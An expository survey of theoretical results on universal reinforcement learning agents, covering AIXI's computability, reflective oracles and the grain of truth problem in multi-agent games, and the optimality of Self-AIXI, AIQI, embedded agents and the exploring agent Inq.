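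For AIXI, even the values are only limit computable because, like Solomonoff's forecasts, they are ratios. Leike and Hutter show the added difficulty with an environment whose probabilities are semicomputable from below. Its first observations select a program at random. Then action $\beta$ gives reward 1 forever, while action $\alpha$ leads to branch $i$ with probability $2^{-(i+1)}$, for $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ In branch $i$, the agent gets reward 1 forever if the program stops on input $i$, and nothing otherwise.

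The two actions tie if and only if the program stops on every input. If it fails to stop only on input 30, $\alpha$ is worse by $2^{-31}$, about half a billionth. A policy that is optimal here and takes $\alpha$ in ties therefore decides whether the program stops on every input. This is a $\Pi_2$ question, so the policy is not limit computable.

This environment is not AIXI's universal mixture, and for AIXI itself Leike and Hutter prove less: AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. If it were, a computable environment could run AIXI's program, give reward 0 while the agent obeys it, and give reward 1 forever after the first departure. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate of its own value would tend to zero. But departing would always be worth at least the prior weight of this environment, so AIXI would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction. (The argument needs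 an endless future. For any single fixed lifetime, a finite table contains the optimal policy, so a program for it exists even if nobody can find it.)

### Accepting a small loss

An agent that accepts a loss of up to $\varepsilon$ doesn't have to recognize ties. In the two-action example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it can compute its choice by running the program for seven steps. If the program hasn't stopped by then, $\beta$ is better by at most $2^{-8}$, or about 0.004, so the agent can take $\alpha$.

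For AIXI, the estimates may still move in either direction, so the agent also needs a rule that stops it from switching forever between two nearly equal actions. It can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is better by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Once the estimates have almost stopped moving, every switch increases the true value by more than $\varepsilon/4$, so only finitely many more can follow. The final choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the agent is limit computable. Leike and Hutter get the same effect by rounding the values to a grid.

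Leike and Hutter's printed proof bounds only the loss from a single choice, and such losses can add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that puts off a permanent reward of 1 by one step loses 0.01, so if it accepts this loss at every step, it may never collect the reward. Allowing a loss of $\varepsilon/2$ at the first step, $\varepsilon/4$ at the second and so on keeps the total below $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter note that the allowed loss can shrink at any computable rate without making the agent harder to compute.

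AIXI can remain incomputable even if a fixed error is allowed. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which some observations encode a program. After such an observation, the action $\alpha$ gives reward ½ forever, while the action $\beta$ gives reward 1 forever if the program stops and reward 0 forever otherwise. This part of the prior has four times the weight of the rest, so the values of the two actions always differ by at least ⅛. Any agent within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore choose $\beta$ exactly when the program stops.

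### Where the agents stand

The table combines the bounds in Leike's thesis and the 2017 paper. A problem is $\Sigma_1$-hard if solving it would solve every $\Sigma_1$ problem, and likewise for $\Pi_2$. $\Sigma_1$-hardness rules out a computable agent, and $\Pi_2$-hardness also rules out a limit computable one. The lower bounds hold for particular environments or universal machines, and a dash means that neither source gives a lower bound.

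| Agent | Exact: upper bound | Exact: lower bound | Within $\varepsilon$: upper bound | Within $\varepsilon$: lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal policy, known computable environment | $\Delta_2$ | – | computable | – |
| Optimal policy, known semicomputable environment | $\Delta_3$ | $\Pi_2$-hard | $\Delta_2$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| AIXI | $\Delta_3$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard | $\Delta_2$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard |
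| AIXI with the 2005 definition of value | $\Delta_4$ | $\Pi_2$-hard | $\Delta_3$ | $\Pi_2$-hard |
| Knowledge-seeking agents, finite horizon | $\Delta_3$ | – | $\Delta_2$ | – |
| BayesExp | $\Delta_3$ | – | $\Delta_2$ | – |

Hutter's 2005 definition of value counts only rewards in histories that continue forever, which matters because programs in AIXI's mixture may stop. Suppose action $\alpha$ gives reward 1 and the environment then ends, while action $\beta$ gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. The 2005 definition ranks $\beta$ higher, although $\alpha$ gives a hundred times the reward. Applying this definition also requires determining which programs go on forever. Leike and Hutter therefore count all rewards, which makes the agent easier to compute and sensibly ranks $\alpha$ above $\beta$.

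Leike and Hutter's abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable. The theorems prove this for the 2005 definition, on some universal machines, but leave it open for the newer one, because a limit computable policy would satisfy both bounds in the AIXI row. The answer depends on how often AIXI's best actions tie. If they tied after only finitely many histories, a program could store the right action for each of those and, for every other history, revise its guess until it settled on the best action. Leike and Hutter list the frequency of ties as an open question for the 2005 definition.

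Both upper bounds for the knowledge-seeking agents rise by one level if the finite horizon is replaced with discounting over an infinite future, because lengthening the horizon adds another limit. AIXI's bound does not rise under the newer definition. Its rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead, like running more programs, can only increase the sums used to calculate its values.

AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant, does not always converge to AIXI as its limits on computing time and proof length increase. AIXItl is computable for each setting of the limits, so raising them produces a computable sequence of guesses at AIXI's actions. If these guesses always settled on the right actions, AIXI would be limit computable, which is false for the 2005 definition on some machines. The Gödel prior gives a more direct counterexample that works for either definition. With that prior, AIXItl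 takes no actions, however high its limits are, while AIXI acts as usual. The limit computable agent within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI avoids this problem because it doesn't need a proof about a program before using it.

### A weakly optimal agent just above the computable level

BayesExp alternates between the most informative policy and the Bayes-optimal one. It follows both exactly, so it faces the problem of ties, and Leike and Hutter expect that it is not limit computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* presents a limit-computable version.

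At step $t$, the new agent compares the available information with BayesExp's threshold $\varepsilon_t$. If there is more than that, it explores for an effective horizon with a policy within $\varepsilon_t/2$ of the most informative one. Otherwise it takes one step with a policy within $2^{-t}$ of Bayes-optimal, a tolerance that is below a millionth by step 20. (The comparison with the threshold can also end in a tie, but the agent can again keep its current answer while the estimate is close.)

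Lattimore's proof for BayesExp carries over with small changes, because each exploration phase still gains at least half the threshold in expectation and the loss of $2^{-t}$ disappears. The agent is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal in all stochastic computable environments if some computable sequence of thresholds meets BayesExp's condition on the horizon.

No computable deterministic policy can achieve weak optimality, because a computable environment can run the policy's program and reward every action except the one it chooses. A computable environment can't do this to the limit computable agent, because no program can determine when the agent's guess at an action is final. For policies, the hierarchy has no level between computable and limit computable, because a program that can confirm the right action after every history can also compute that action by waiting for the confirmation.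 Limit computable is therefore the lowest level at which weak optimality is possible.

A real machine can't use this result directly, because it has to act on the guess it has after a finite time. Suppose it runs the limit computable agent for $2^t$ operations at step $t$ and then takes the action currently guessed. This policy is computable, so in some computable environment it gets reward 0 at every step while 1 is available. At some step in that environment, it must have acted on a guess that more computation would have changed. The same is true for every other computable schedule, however many operations it allows.

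Letting the machine flip coins does not help either, although Lattimore and Hutter left this case open. An environment can calculate the machine's action probabilities and always reward an action that the machine takes with probability at most about ½. The environments that rule out a common bound on bad steps work in much the same way.

Such an environment must do all of the machine's computing at every step, so the argument doesn't rule out a machine that becomes weakly optimal in every environment that has much less computing power than the machine does. For smaller classes of environments that a program can list, a real machine can run the 2011 agent that explores in bursts.

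## 2016–2026: environments that contain other learning agents

AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is outside AIXI's environment class, and all guarantees for the realizable case, including on-policy value convergence, no longer apply. Adding the second agent to the class does not generally solve this. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, so a Bayesian agent for the larger class would typically be outside that class too.

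Hutter listed this problem as an open question in 2009. The 2016 paper solves it for a class that contains all computable environments, and later researchers used the same method for agents that predict their own behaviour.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had already studied this problem in repeated games. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the case ε = 0. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether agents with private beliefs about each other would learn to play a Nash equilibrium. Their agents play the same game in every round, know their own payoffs, see all actions and act optimally under their beliefs. If each agent gives positive prior weight to the policies the others actually follow, a condition known as the grain of truth, their play eventually comes close to that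 of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The condition is circular because each agent's policy depends on its beliefs, which have to cover the policies of other agents, and those policies depend on those agents' own beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies of agents whose priors cover the class.

Small classes of this kind are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round, but both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the class consists of the policies $\pi_t$ that cooperate until step $t$ or until the other agent defects, and defect forever after. Against an opponent from this class, the best plan is to cooperate until a defection seems imminent and then defect forever, which is also one of the policies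 $\pi_t$. If we add "tit for tat", which repeats the opponent's last action, the Bayes-optimal policy is no longer in the class. For example, it may now be better to cooperate again after a defection, to find out whether the opponent will do the same.

Matching pennies shows why larger classes are difficult. Two agents each choose $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and agent 2 gets it if they differ. If agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will probably choose $\alpha$, it chooses $\alpha$, but if agent 2 predicts this, it chooses $\beta$. Two agents that predict each other correctly must therefore both choose each action with probability 1/2. A Bayesian agent has no reason to randomize unless its two actions have exactly the same value, and even then it could just as well pick one.

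Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe two impossibility results that build on this difficulty. John Nachbar proved that for games like matching pennies no class of policies has all of these properties:

- Learnability: each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a policy, such as swapping the two actions, never lead out of the class.
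- Purity: for some fixed $\varepsilon$, every randomizing policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions to which the original gives a probability above $\varepsilon$.
- Consistency: each agent always has a nearly best response in the class.

Let $\pi$ be agent 1's nearly best response to its beliefs, and let $\pi'$ be the deterministic counterpart of $\pi$. By symmetry, the class also contains a policy for agent 2 that beats $\pi'$ in every round. When this policy plays against $\pi'$, agent 1's forecasts eventually become accurate, so a nearly best response would match agent 2's action in almost every round. But agent 2 always plays the opposite of $\pi'$, and $\pi$ chooses the same action as $\pi'$ with probability above $\varepsilon$. So $\pi$ keeps losing a fixed share of rounds it could have won, which contradicts the assumption that it is nearly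 optimal.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young obtained their result by changing the payoffs slightly. Suppose agent 1 gets 1.013 instead of 1 for matching on $\alpha$, and cares only about the current round. It is then indifferent between its two actions only if it believes agent 2 will choose $\alpha$ with probability exactly 1/2.013, about 0.497. If the size of the bonus is drawn from a continuous distribution, an exact tie has probability zero. Without a tie, agent 1 acts deterministically, and agent 2 either fails to learn to predict it or exploits it. With probability one, the agents neither learn to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium.

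### Reflective oracles

A program can predict what another program will do by simulating it, but if the other program is also simulating the first, neither simulation ends. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Programs can query a shared device about each other's output instead of simulating each other, even when the programs they ask about also query the device.

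A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$. It asks whether $T$, run on $x$, outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. The programs may toss coins. The oracle must follow two rules:

1. If $T$ outputs 1 with a probability above $p$, the oracle answers "yes".
2. If $T$ outputs 0 with a probability above $1-p$, the oracle answers "no".

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

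A program can be written to contradict the oracle's answer about its own output. Let $T$ query whether it outputs 1 with probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong, because $T$ would always output 0 if the oracle always answered "yes", and always output 1 if it always answered "no". Suppose instead that the oracle answers "yes" with probability $q$, so that $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below ½, then $1-q$ would be above ½ and the rules would require the oracle to answer "yes" every time. If $q$ were above ½, they would require it to answer "no" every time. At $q = ½$, $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so neither rule applies and the oracle may answer randomly. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the oracle can answer "yes" with probability 0.7.

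Matching pennies works the same way. Suppose two programs play a single round, and each asks the oracle whether the other will choose $\alpha$ with probability above ½. Program 1 then chooses the other's more likely action, and program 2 chooses the other's less likely action. If program 2 chose $\alpha$ with probability 0.6, the oracle would have to answer yes to program 1. Program 1 would then always choose $\alpha$, so program 2 would always choose $\beta$, contradicting the 0.6. The only consistent answers make both programs choose each action with probability ½, which is the Nash equilibrium.

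The oracle must also answer queries about programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The rules require "yes" for thresholds below 0.3 and "no" for thresholds above 0.5. Wyeth and colleagues require the answers to switch from "yes" to "no" at a single cutoff in between, say 0.42. The oracle then answers as if the program always finished and output 1 with probability 0.42. Another program can find this number to within a millionth with 20 queries, halving the range each time.

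The original proof showed that such an oracle exists but not how to construct one, and Leike and colleagues later gave a procedure that approximates one. At stage $k$, the procedure considers tables that assign a "yes" probability, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, to each of the first $k$ queries on a fixed list. It tests a table by running the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and checking for violations of the two rules. If a table passes, the procedure tries to extend it to stage $k+1$, and backtracks if no extension passes. Stage 10 already has about $10^{30}$ possible tables, but the number is finite at every stage, so the procedure can backtrack to any stage only finitely often. Its tables eventually settle, and their limit is a reflective oracle.

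At least one reflective oracle is therefore limit computable. The same paper proves that no program can solve the halting problem by querying an arbitrary reflective oracle. The oracle's freedom to randomize removes the information the program would need.

### A class that contains its own Bayes-optimal policies

Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments that a program with a fixed reflective oracle can compute. This class contains every computable environment. It is also easier to list than the class of computable environments, because every program defines an environment once the oracle fills in any missing probability.

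The class contains its own Bayesian mixture. Updating the mixture's weights requires dividing by the probability of the history so far, which one can only approximate for an ordinary universal prior. Here a program can sum the environments' predictions from below and use the oracle's completed version of its own past predictions as the divisor. This isn't circular, because the divisor depends only on a shorter history. The completed mixture dominates all the other environments in the class, just as Solomonoff's prior does.

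What remains is to choose the best action, and here exact ties had been the obstacle for AIXI. The oracle resolves them. If $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ are the optimal values after the two actions, one can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\bigr)$$

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds ½. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle must answer "yes" and the agent takes $\alpha$. With equal values, the probability is exactly ½, the oracle may answer as it likes, and either action is optimal. The agent never has to establish that there is a tie.

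The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore computable with the oracle, so the class includes environments that contain a second Bayesian agent of this kind. Both agents have a grain of truth about each other, and if the oracle is limit computable, so are they. Leike states the result for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, including Solomonoff-style weights.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because the class lacks purity. One policy in the class queries the oracle at step $t$ for what program number $t$ would do, then does the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the class is program number $t$ for some $t$, and at step $t$ it takes an action that the contrary policy never takes, so the contrary policy has no deterministic counterpart in the class. Deterministic optimal policies still exist for every environment in the class, but they are typically not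 computable with the oracle.

Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the class is countable and so cannot include arbitrary real-valued payoffs. In the example with the bonus of 0.013, the oracle can make agent 1's forecast exactly 1/2.013 because it determines how to complete the programs in the mixture that never halt. However, the solution depends on agents facing exact ties and randomizing in just the right proportions. The theorem would still be an objection if the payoffs could change by an arbitrary real number.

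### When agents learn to play an equilibrium

If the agents know which game they are playing, a grain of truth is enough for convergence. Leike and colleagues said that this follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem for repeated games, provided that all agents know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later found that this claim lacked a proof and that the condition was unnecessary. They supplied what the proof needed, a single policy in the class that dominates every policy in it. An agent that models each opponent by this policy gives positive weight to everything the opponents might do.

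In matching pennies with a discount factor close to 0, such agents eventually choose each action with probability about ½. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because no agent explores deliberately and Bayes-optimal policies never need to randomize. The oracle supplies the randomness when the agents' beliefs give the two actions equal expected value.

When the game is also unknown, Bayes-optimal agents may never reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, agent 1 might repeat $\alpha\alpha\beta$ while agent 2 always plays $\alpha$, so that agent 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and agent 2 wins one third. With suitable dogmatic priors, under which any departure from these policies probably leads to permanent zero reward, both agents keep to them forever, even though agent 1 could win the next few rounds by playing only $\alpha$, and agent 2 could win them by playing the opposite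 of agent 1's pattern. Both have a grain of truth, and both correctly predict what they see. Kalai and Lehrer's agents cannot hold such beliefs, since they know the payoffs.

Thompson samplers do reach an equilibrium in the limit. Suppose the game and all policies are computable with the same reflective oracle, and every policy is asymptotically optimal in mean for the oracle class. Leike and colleagues prove that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that each agent is playing an $\varepsilon$-best response then tends to 1. An $\varepsilon$-best response is a policy whose value from the current history onwards is within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable against the other agents' policies.

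The proof is short because it reuses the single-agent theorem for Thompson sampling. From one agent's point of view, the game and all the other agents together form a single environment, which is in the class because everything in it uses the same oracle. The theorem therefore applies to each agent separately. If the expected gap has fallen to 0.001 for both agents in a two-player game, each gap exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 1%, so both agents are within 0.1 of a best response with probability at least 98%. The game does not have to be repeated, and the agents do not have to know that other agents exist.

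Thompson sampling needs one assumption that the Bayesian mixture does not. Solomonoff-style weights add up to less than one, which the 2016 paper treats as unimportant. This is true for the mixture, because the oracle fills in the missing probability, but an agent that draws an environment from such weights may draw nothing. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require weights that add up to one and that a program with the oracle can compute to any accuracy.

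The theorem allows equilibria that are bad for every agent. Two agents that have both fallen into traps are playing best responses, since neither can improve its outcome. Defecting forever is also an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents do not necessarily learn what would happen after histories that never occur, so their policies may contain threats or promises that would be against their interests to carry out. By contrast, agents that know both the game and each other's policies can play an equilibrium that also holds after those histories. Leike and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists in every computable game and is limit computable.

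The assumption that all agents share the same oracle may be the hardest to accept. In a variant of the single-round game, both programs win if their choices match, and each chooses what the other is more likely to choose. One reflective oracle can make both choose $\alpha$, and another can make both choose $\beta$. If the programs consult different oracles, their choices may not match. Sharing an oracle therefore helps coordinate the agents. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

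### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

An agent that predicts its own behaviour can at least be expected to share an oracle with itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. AIXI plans by working through every possible sequence of future actions. Self-AIXI instead has a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies that it might be following, and learns from its own past actions which of them fits. At each step, it takes the action

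$$\arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected value, in the environment mixture $\xi$, of taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent improves only its next action, but as its self-prediction comes to reflect these improvements, the value estimates improve as well. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to practical systems that train a model to imitate the results of an expensive search and then use it to narrow later searches.

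Self-AIXI can fail if it wrongly predicts its own actions in situations it avoids. Suppose that in every round action $\beta$ gives 0.4 and ends the round, while action $\alpha$ leads to a further choice between 1 and 0. Self-AIXI would choose the 1 if it reached that choice. But if its prior gives only a 0.3 probability to policies that choose the 1, it values $\alpha$ at 0.3 and takes $\beta$ (ignoring later rounds). It therefore never reaches the further choice and never observes itself choosing the 1. AIXI, with the same knowledge of the environment, takes $\alpha$ immediately.

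Catt and colleagues' convergence argument excludes such cases by assuming that the agent is sensible after histories it doesn't produce. Wyeth and colleagues object that nobody has shown this condition to hold for any pair of policy and environment classes. They also point out that the argument assumes, but doesn't construct, a policy class that contains Self-AIXI, and they use a reflective oracle to construct one. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI still needs enough exploration to collect the right data.

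Kim and Lee add the exploration explicitly by having the agent take a uniformly random action with a small fixed probability $\tau$ at every step. In the example with $\tau = 0.1$, the agent takes $\alpha$ at least 5% of the time and then chooses the reward of 1 in 95% of those cases. Its estimate for $\alpha$ rises from 0.3 to about 0.95, and it switches to $\alpha$. With this change, Self-AIXI's value eventually stays close to optimal without the disputed condition, with a gap that depends on $\tau$, as long as the classes contain the true environment and the agent's own policy.

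### AIQI: learning returns without a model of the environment

Kim and Lee's own agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), also drops the model of the environment, which makes it model-free. For each available action, it predicts the return (the discounted sum of future rewards) rather than percepts, and it usually takes the action with the highest expected return. Kim and Lee present it as the first model-free agent with an optimality guarantee in general reinforcement learning.

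AIQI predicts the return truncated to $H$ steps and rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. With a discount factor of ½, $H = 3$ and $M = 10$, the rewards 1, 0, 1 give a return of ½ × (1 + 0 + ¼) = 0.625, which it records as 0.6.

The agent learns each return after a delay. For example, it knows the return from step 20 only after it receives the reward at step 22. AIQI therefore uses $N$ separate predictors, with $N \ge H$. Each predictor uses a copy of the history into which the agent has inserted the returns from every $N$-th step. If $N = 5$, the copy used at step 23 includes the returns from steps 3, 8, 13 and 18, which are all complete by then.

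At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Select the predictor for the current step, and insert the completed returns into its copy of the history.
2. For each action, calculate the expected return under a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors.
3. With probability $1-\tau$, take the action with the highest expected return. Otherwise, take a uniformly random action.

The grain of truth condition is that each of the $N$ mixtures gives positive weight to the distribution of returns that AIQI's own policy produces in the true environment. This is circular again, since the policy depends on the mixtures. A reflective oracle solves the problem if the environment is computable with the oracle, the mixtures cover all return-predictors computable with the oracle, and the agent may break ties at random.

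Under this condition, Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, so with probability one the gap between its value and the optimal value eventually stays below any number larger than $\varepsilon$. The 2011 impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because AIQI randomizes at every step. For a given $\varepsilon$ and discount factor $\gamma$, the parameters must satisfy

$$\tau \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad M \ge \frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\qquad N \ge H + \log_\gamma \frac{\varepsilon}{5}$$

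and $H$ must be at least the effective horizon for a tolerance of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this means exploring at most once in 1,000 steps, rounding to thousandths, looking 66 steps ahead and using 104 predictors.

The proof begins with dominance, which makes the predicted returns converge to the true ones on the agent's own history. That is not enough, because a better plan may lead through histories that the agent rarely produces. But AIQI takes each of the $|\mathcal A|$ actions with probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal A|$, so any sequence of $\ell$ actions has probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal A|)^\ell$. A large error after such a sequence would therefore cause an error, perhaps tiny, in the agent's predictions about its actual future. Since those errors vanish, the predictions also become accurate along every plan of up to $N-H+1$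 steps.

Accurate return estimates imply that AIQI can gain very little by changing only its next action. Let $\delta_1(h)$ be this possible gain after history $h$, and $\delta(h)$ the whole gap to the optimal value. Kim and Lee show that

$$\delta(h) \;\le\; \delta_1(h) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(h')\bigr]$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later, after the action for which the optimal value most exceeds AIQI's. Applying the inequality again to $\delta(h')$, and repeating this over $L = N-H+1$ steps, leaves a discounted sum of one-step gains plus a remainder of at most $\gamma^L$. In the limit, the remainder is at most $\varepsilon/5$, and the losses from rounding, from the shortened return and from exploration are also at most $\varepsilon/5$ each. The last fifth covers the prediction errors.

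How long this takes is unknown, and the proof requires extremely accurate predictions. In the numerical example with two actions, a plan of 39 steps may have a probability as low as about $10^{-129}$, and the argument applies only once the agent's predictions about its own future are roughly that accurate. The theorem also requires discount weights that shrink at least geometrically, which excludes growing horizons.

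Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not guaranteed to be self-optimizing. If some policy can do well from a given history, a self-optimizing policy also does well from it, even when another policy produced that history. AIQI may fail to do so because the returns in such a history show how good an action was for the policy that took it, rather than for AIQI.

Kim and Lee's counterexample uses a single environment made of short episodes. In the two-step version, the agent receives a reward at the end of each episode: 1 if it chose action 1 twice, 0 if it chose action 1 and then something else, and 0.3 if it started with any other action. Suppose the earlier policy, after starting with action 1, chose it again only 15% of the time. Starting with action 1 then earned 0.15 on average, compared with 0.3 for starting differently, so AIQI learns to start differently. Always taking action 1 earns 1 per episode,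 and AIXI with this one-member class would choose that policy immediately because it knows the environment. The theorem concerns AIQI's value when it takes over and does not settle whether AIQI would later correct the mistake through its own exploration.

The optimality theorem extends to games. If every agent runs AIQI with parameters for $\varepsilon/2$ and has a grain of truth about its environment, the agents converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with probability one. For Thompson samplers, the probability of being near equilibrium at a given step tends to 1, but they may keep departing from it. This weaker guarantee holds for every $\varepsilon$, whereas AIQI's designer has to fix $\varepsilon$ in advance.

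### Agents that treat themselves as part of the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its own action is evidence about which policy it is following, but not about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their embedded Bayesian agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent's actions and percepts together. An agent's own action is then evidence about what a similar agent will do.

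This can change the best action in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent should defect if it assigns the same probability to the other's cooperation whichever action it takes, because defecting gives it more whether the other cooperates or defects. But suppose an embedded agent thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability 0.9. It expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 given that it cooperates and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 given that it defects, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever the probability of a matching choice is above 5/7.

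Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, which here is cooperation. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about, and it recommends defection because neither agent's choice affects the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential view is right for agents that are part of the world they predict, such as AI systems built from the same base model.

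Mutual cooperation in a single round is not a Nash equilibrium, so the paper defines two new equilibria. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is optimal given the true similarities between the agents, while in a subjective embedded equilibrium it need only be optimal given the agent's own beliefs about those similarities. The paper proves that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, and it uses reflective oracles to construct agents with such a grain of truth over all computable universes.

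The subjective kind is a weak standard because an agent can meet it by acting optimally under beliefs that are untested or wrong. An agent may always cooperate, for example, because it believes that if it defected, the other would defect at the same time. It then never finds out whether this is true. The dogmatic players of matching pennies also act optimally by their own beliefs, though each could win more by departing from its pattern.

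## 2019–2026: exploration, traps and asking for help

The 2011 impossibility theorem covers only deterministic policies, and in 2016 nobody knew whether a randomized policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent with such a policy in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* and called it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. A year later they proved that strongly asymptotically optimal agents end up in every trap that stays within their reach. Several later proposals let the agent ask for help.

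### What randomness changes

A smaller version of the lock from Lattimore and Hutter's proof shows how randomness helps. "Up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. In the first environment, these rewards never change. In the others, a lock appears at some step, after which three "downs" in a row open it and bring a reward of 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, opening the lock is worth 0.73. A deterministic agent that is strongly optimal in the first environment must eventually stop choosing "down" three times in a row, so it never opens a lock that appears after that.

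Suppose the agent instead plays "down" at each step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, independently of its other choices. At step 1,000 the probability is 0.1, which lowers the average reward by 0.05 per step. At step one million the probability is 0.01 and the loss is 0.005. This loss tends to zero, so the agent is strongly optimal if there is no lock. A run of three "downs" starting at step $t$ has a probability of about $t^{-1/3} \cdot t^{-1/3} \cdot t^{-1/3} = 1/t$. These probabilities add up to infinity, even if we count only runs that don't overlap. Since the choices are independent, a full run occurs with probability one, no matter when the lock appears.

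An agent facing a closed lock has roughly an even chance of opening it each time its age doubles, so its expected wait is infinite.

This schedule works for three moves but not for four. The probabilities of a run of four, $t^{-4/3}$, add up to only about 0.3 from step 1,000 onwards, so a lock that appears at that step will probably stay closed. Playing "down" with probability $1/\ln t$ would open locks of any fixed length. But it can fail on a lock that needs only a single "down" if the lock works only at steps 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. The probability $1/\ln t$ halves from each of these steps to the next, so the agent may miss all of them. For any computable schedule whose probabilities tend to zero, some computable environment has opportunities so far apart that the agent may miss every one.

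### How Inq explores

Inq has no fixed schedule. Like BayesExp, it explores according to how much it expects to learn. For every number of steps $m$, it finds the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain, which Cohen and colleagues call an expedition. At each step, it may take the first action of a new expedition or the next action of one planned $k$ steps ago. The probability of taking the action from a particular expedition is

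$$\rho_{m,k} = \min\Bigl\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}\Bigr\}$$

where $V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information gain expected when that expedition was planned, and $\eta$ is a constant. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first term in the brackets keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one. For three-step expeditions it is 1/36. Inq has to choose the same expedition three times in a row to complete it, so the probability of completing one is at most about 1 in 47,000. An agent that committed to whole expeditions would complete them more often, but it would keep losing value halfway through them, as Thompson sampling does.

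Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's value approaches the optimal value with probability one in every stochastic computable environment, under three assumptions. The true environment must have positive prior weight, the prior must have finite entropy, and the effective horizon for each tolerance must stay below some fixed length at every age. Geometric discounting satisfies the last assumption. To satisfy the second, they use weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$, which favour short programs slightly more strongly than the usual $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

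The proof relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain. If an $m$-step expedition has probability $\rho$ at each step, Inq completes it with probability $\rho^m$, and its expected gain is at least $\rho/\eta$. Summing over all steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \rho_{m,0}(t)^{m+1}\Bigr] \;\le\; \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w_\mu}$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior and $w_\mu$ the prior weight of the true environment. The sum is finite, so the exploration probabilities tend to zero. They can do so only if even the most informative expedition has almost nothing left to teach, and then, as with BayesExp, the Bayes-optimal action is nearly optimal in the true environment.

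The bound allows a lot of exploration before that point. With $\eta = 1$, an entropy of 10 and a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, the probability of a particular three-step expedition could stay at 0.01 for about $3 \times 10^{15}$ steps.

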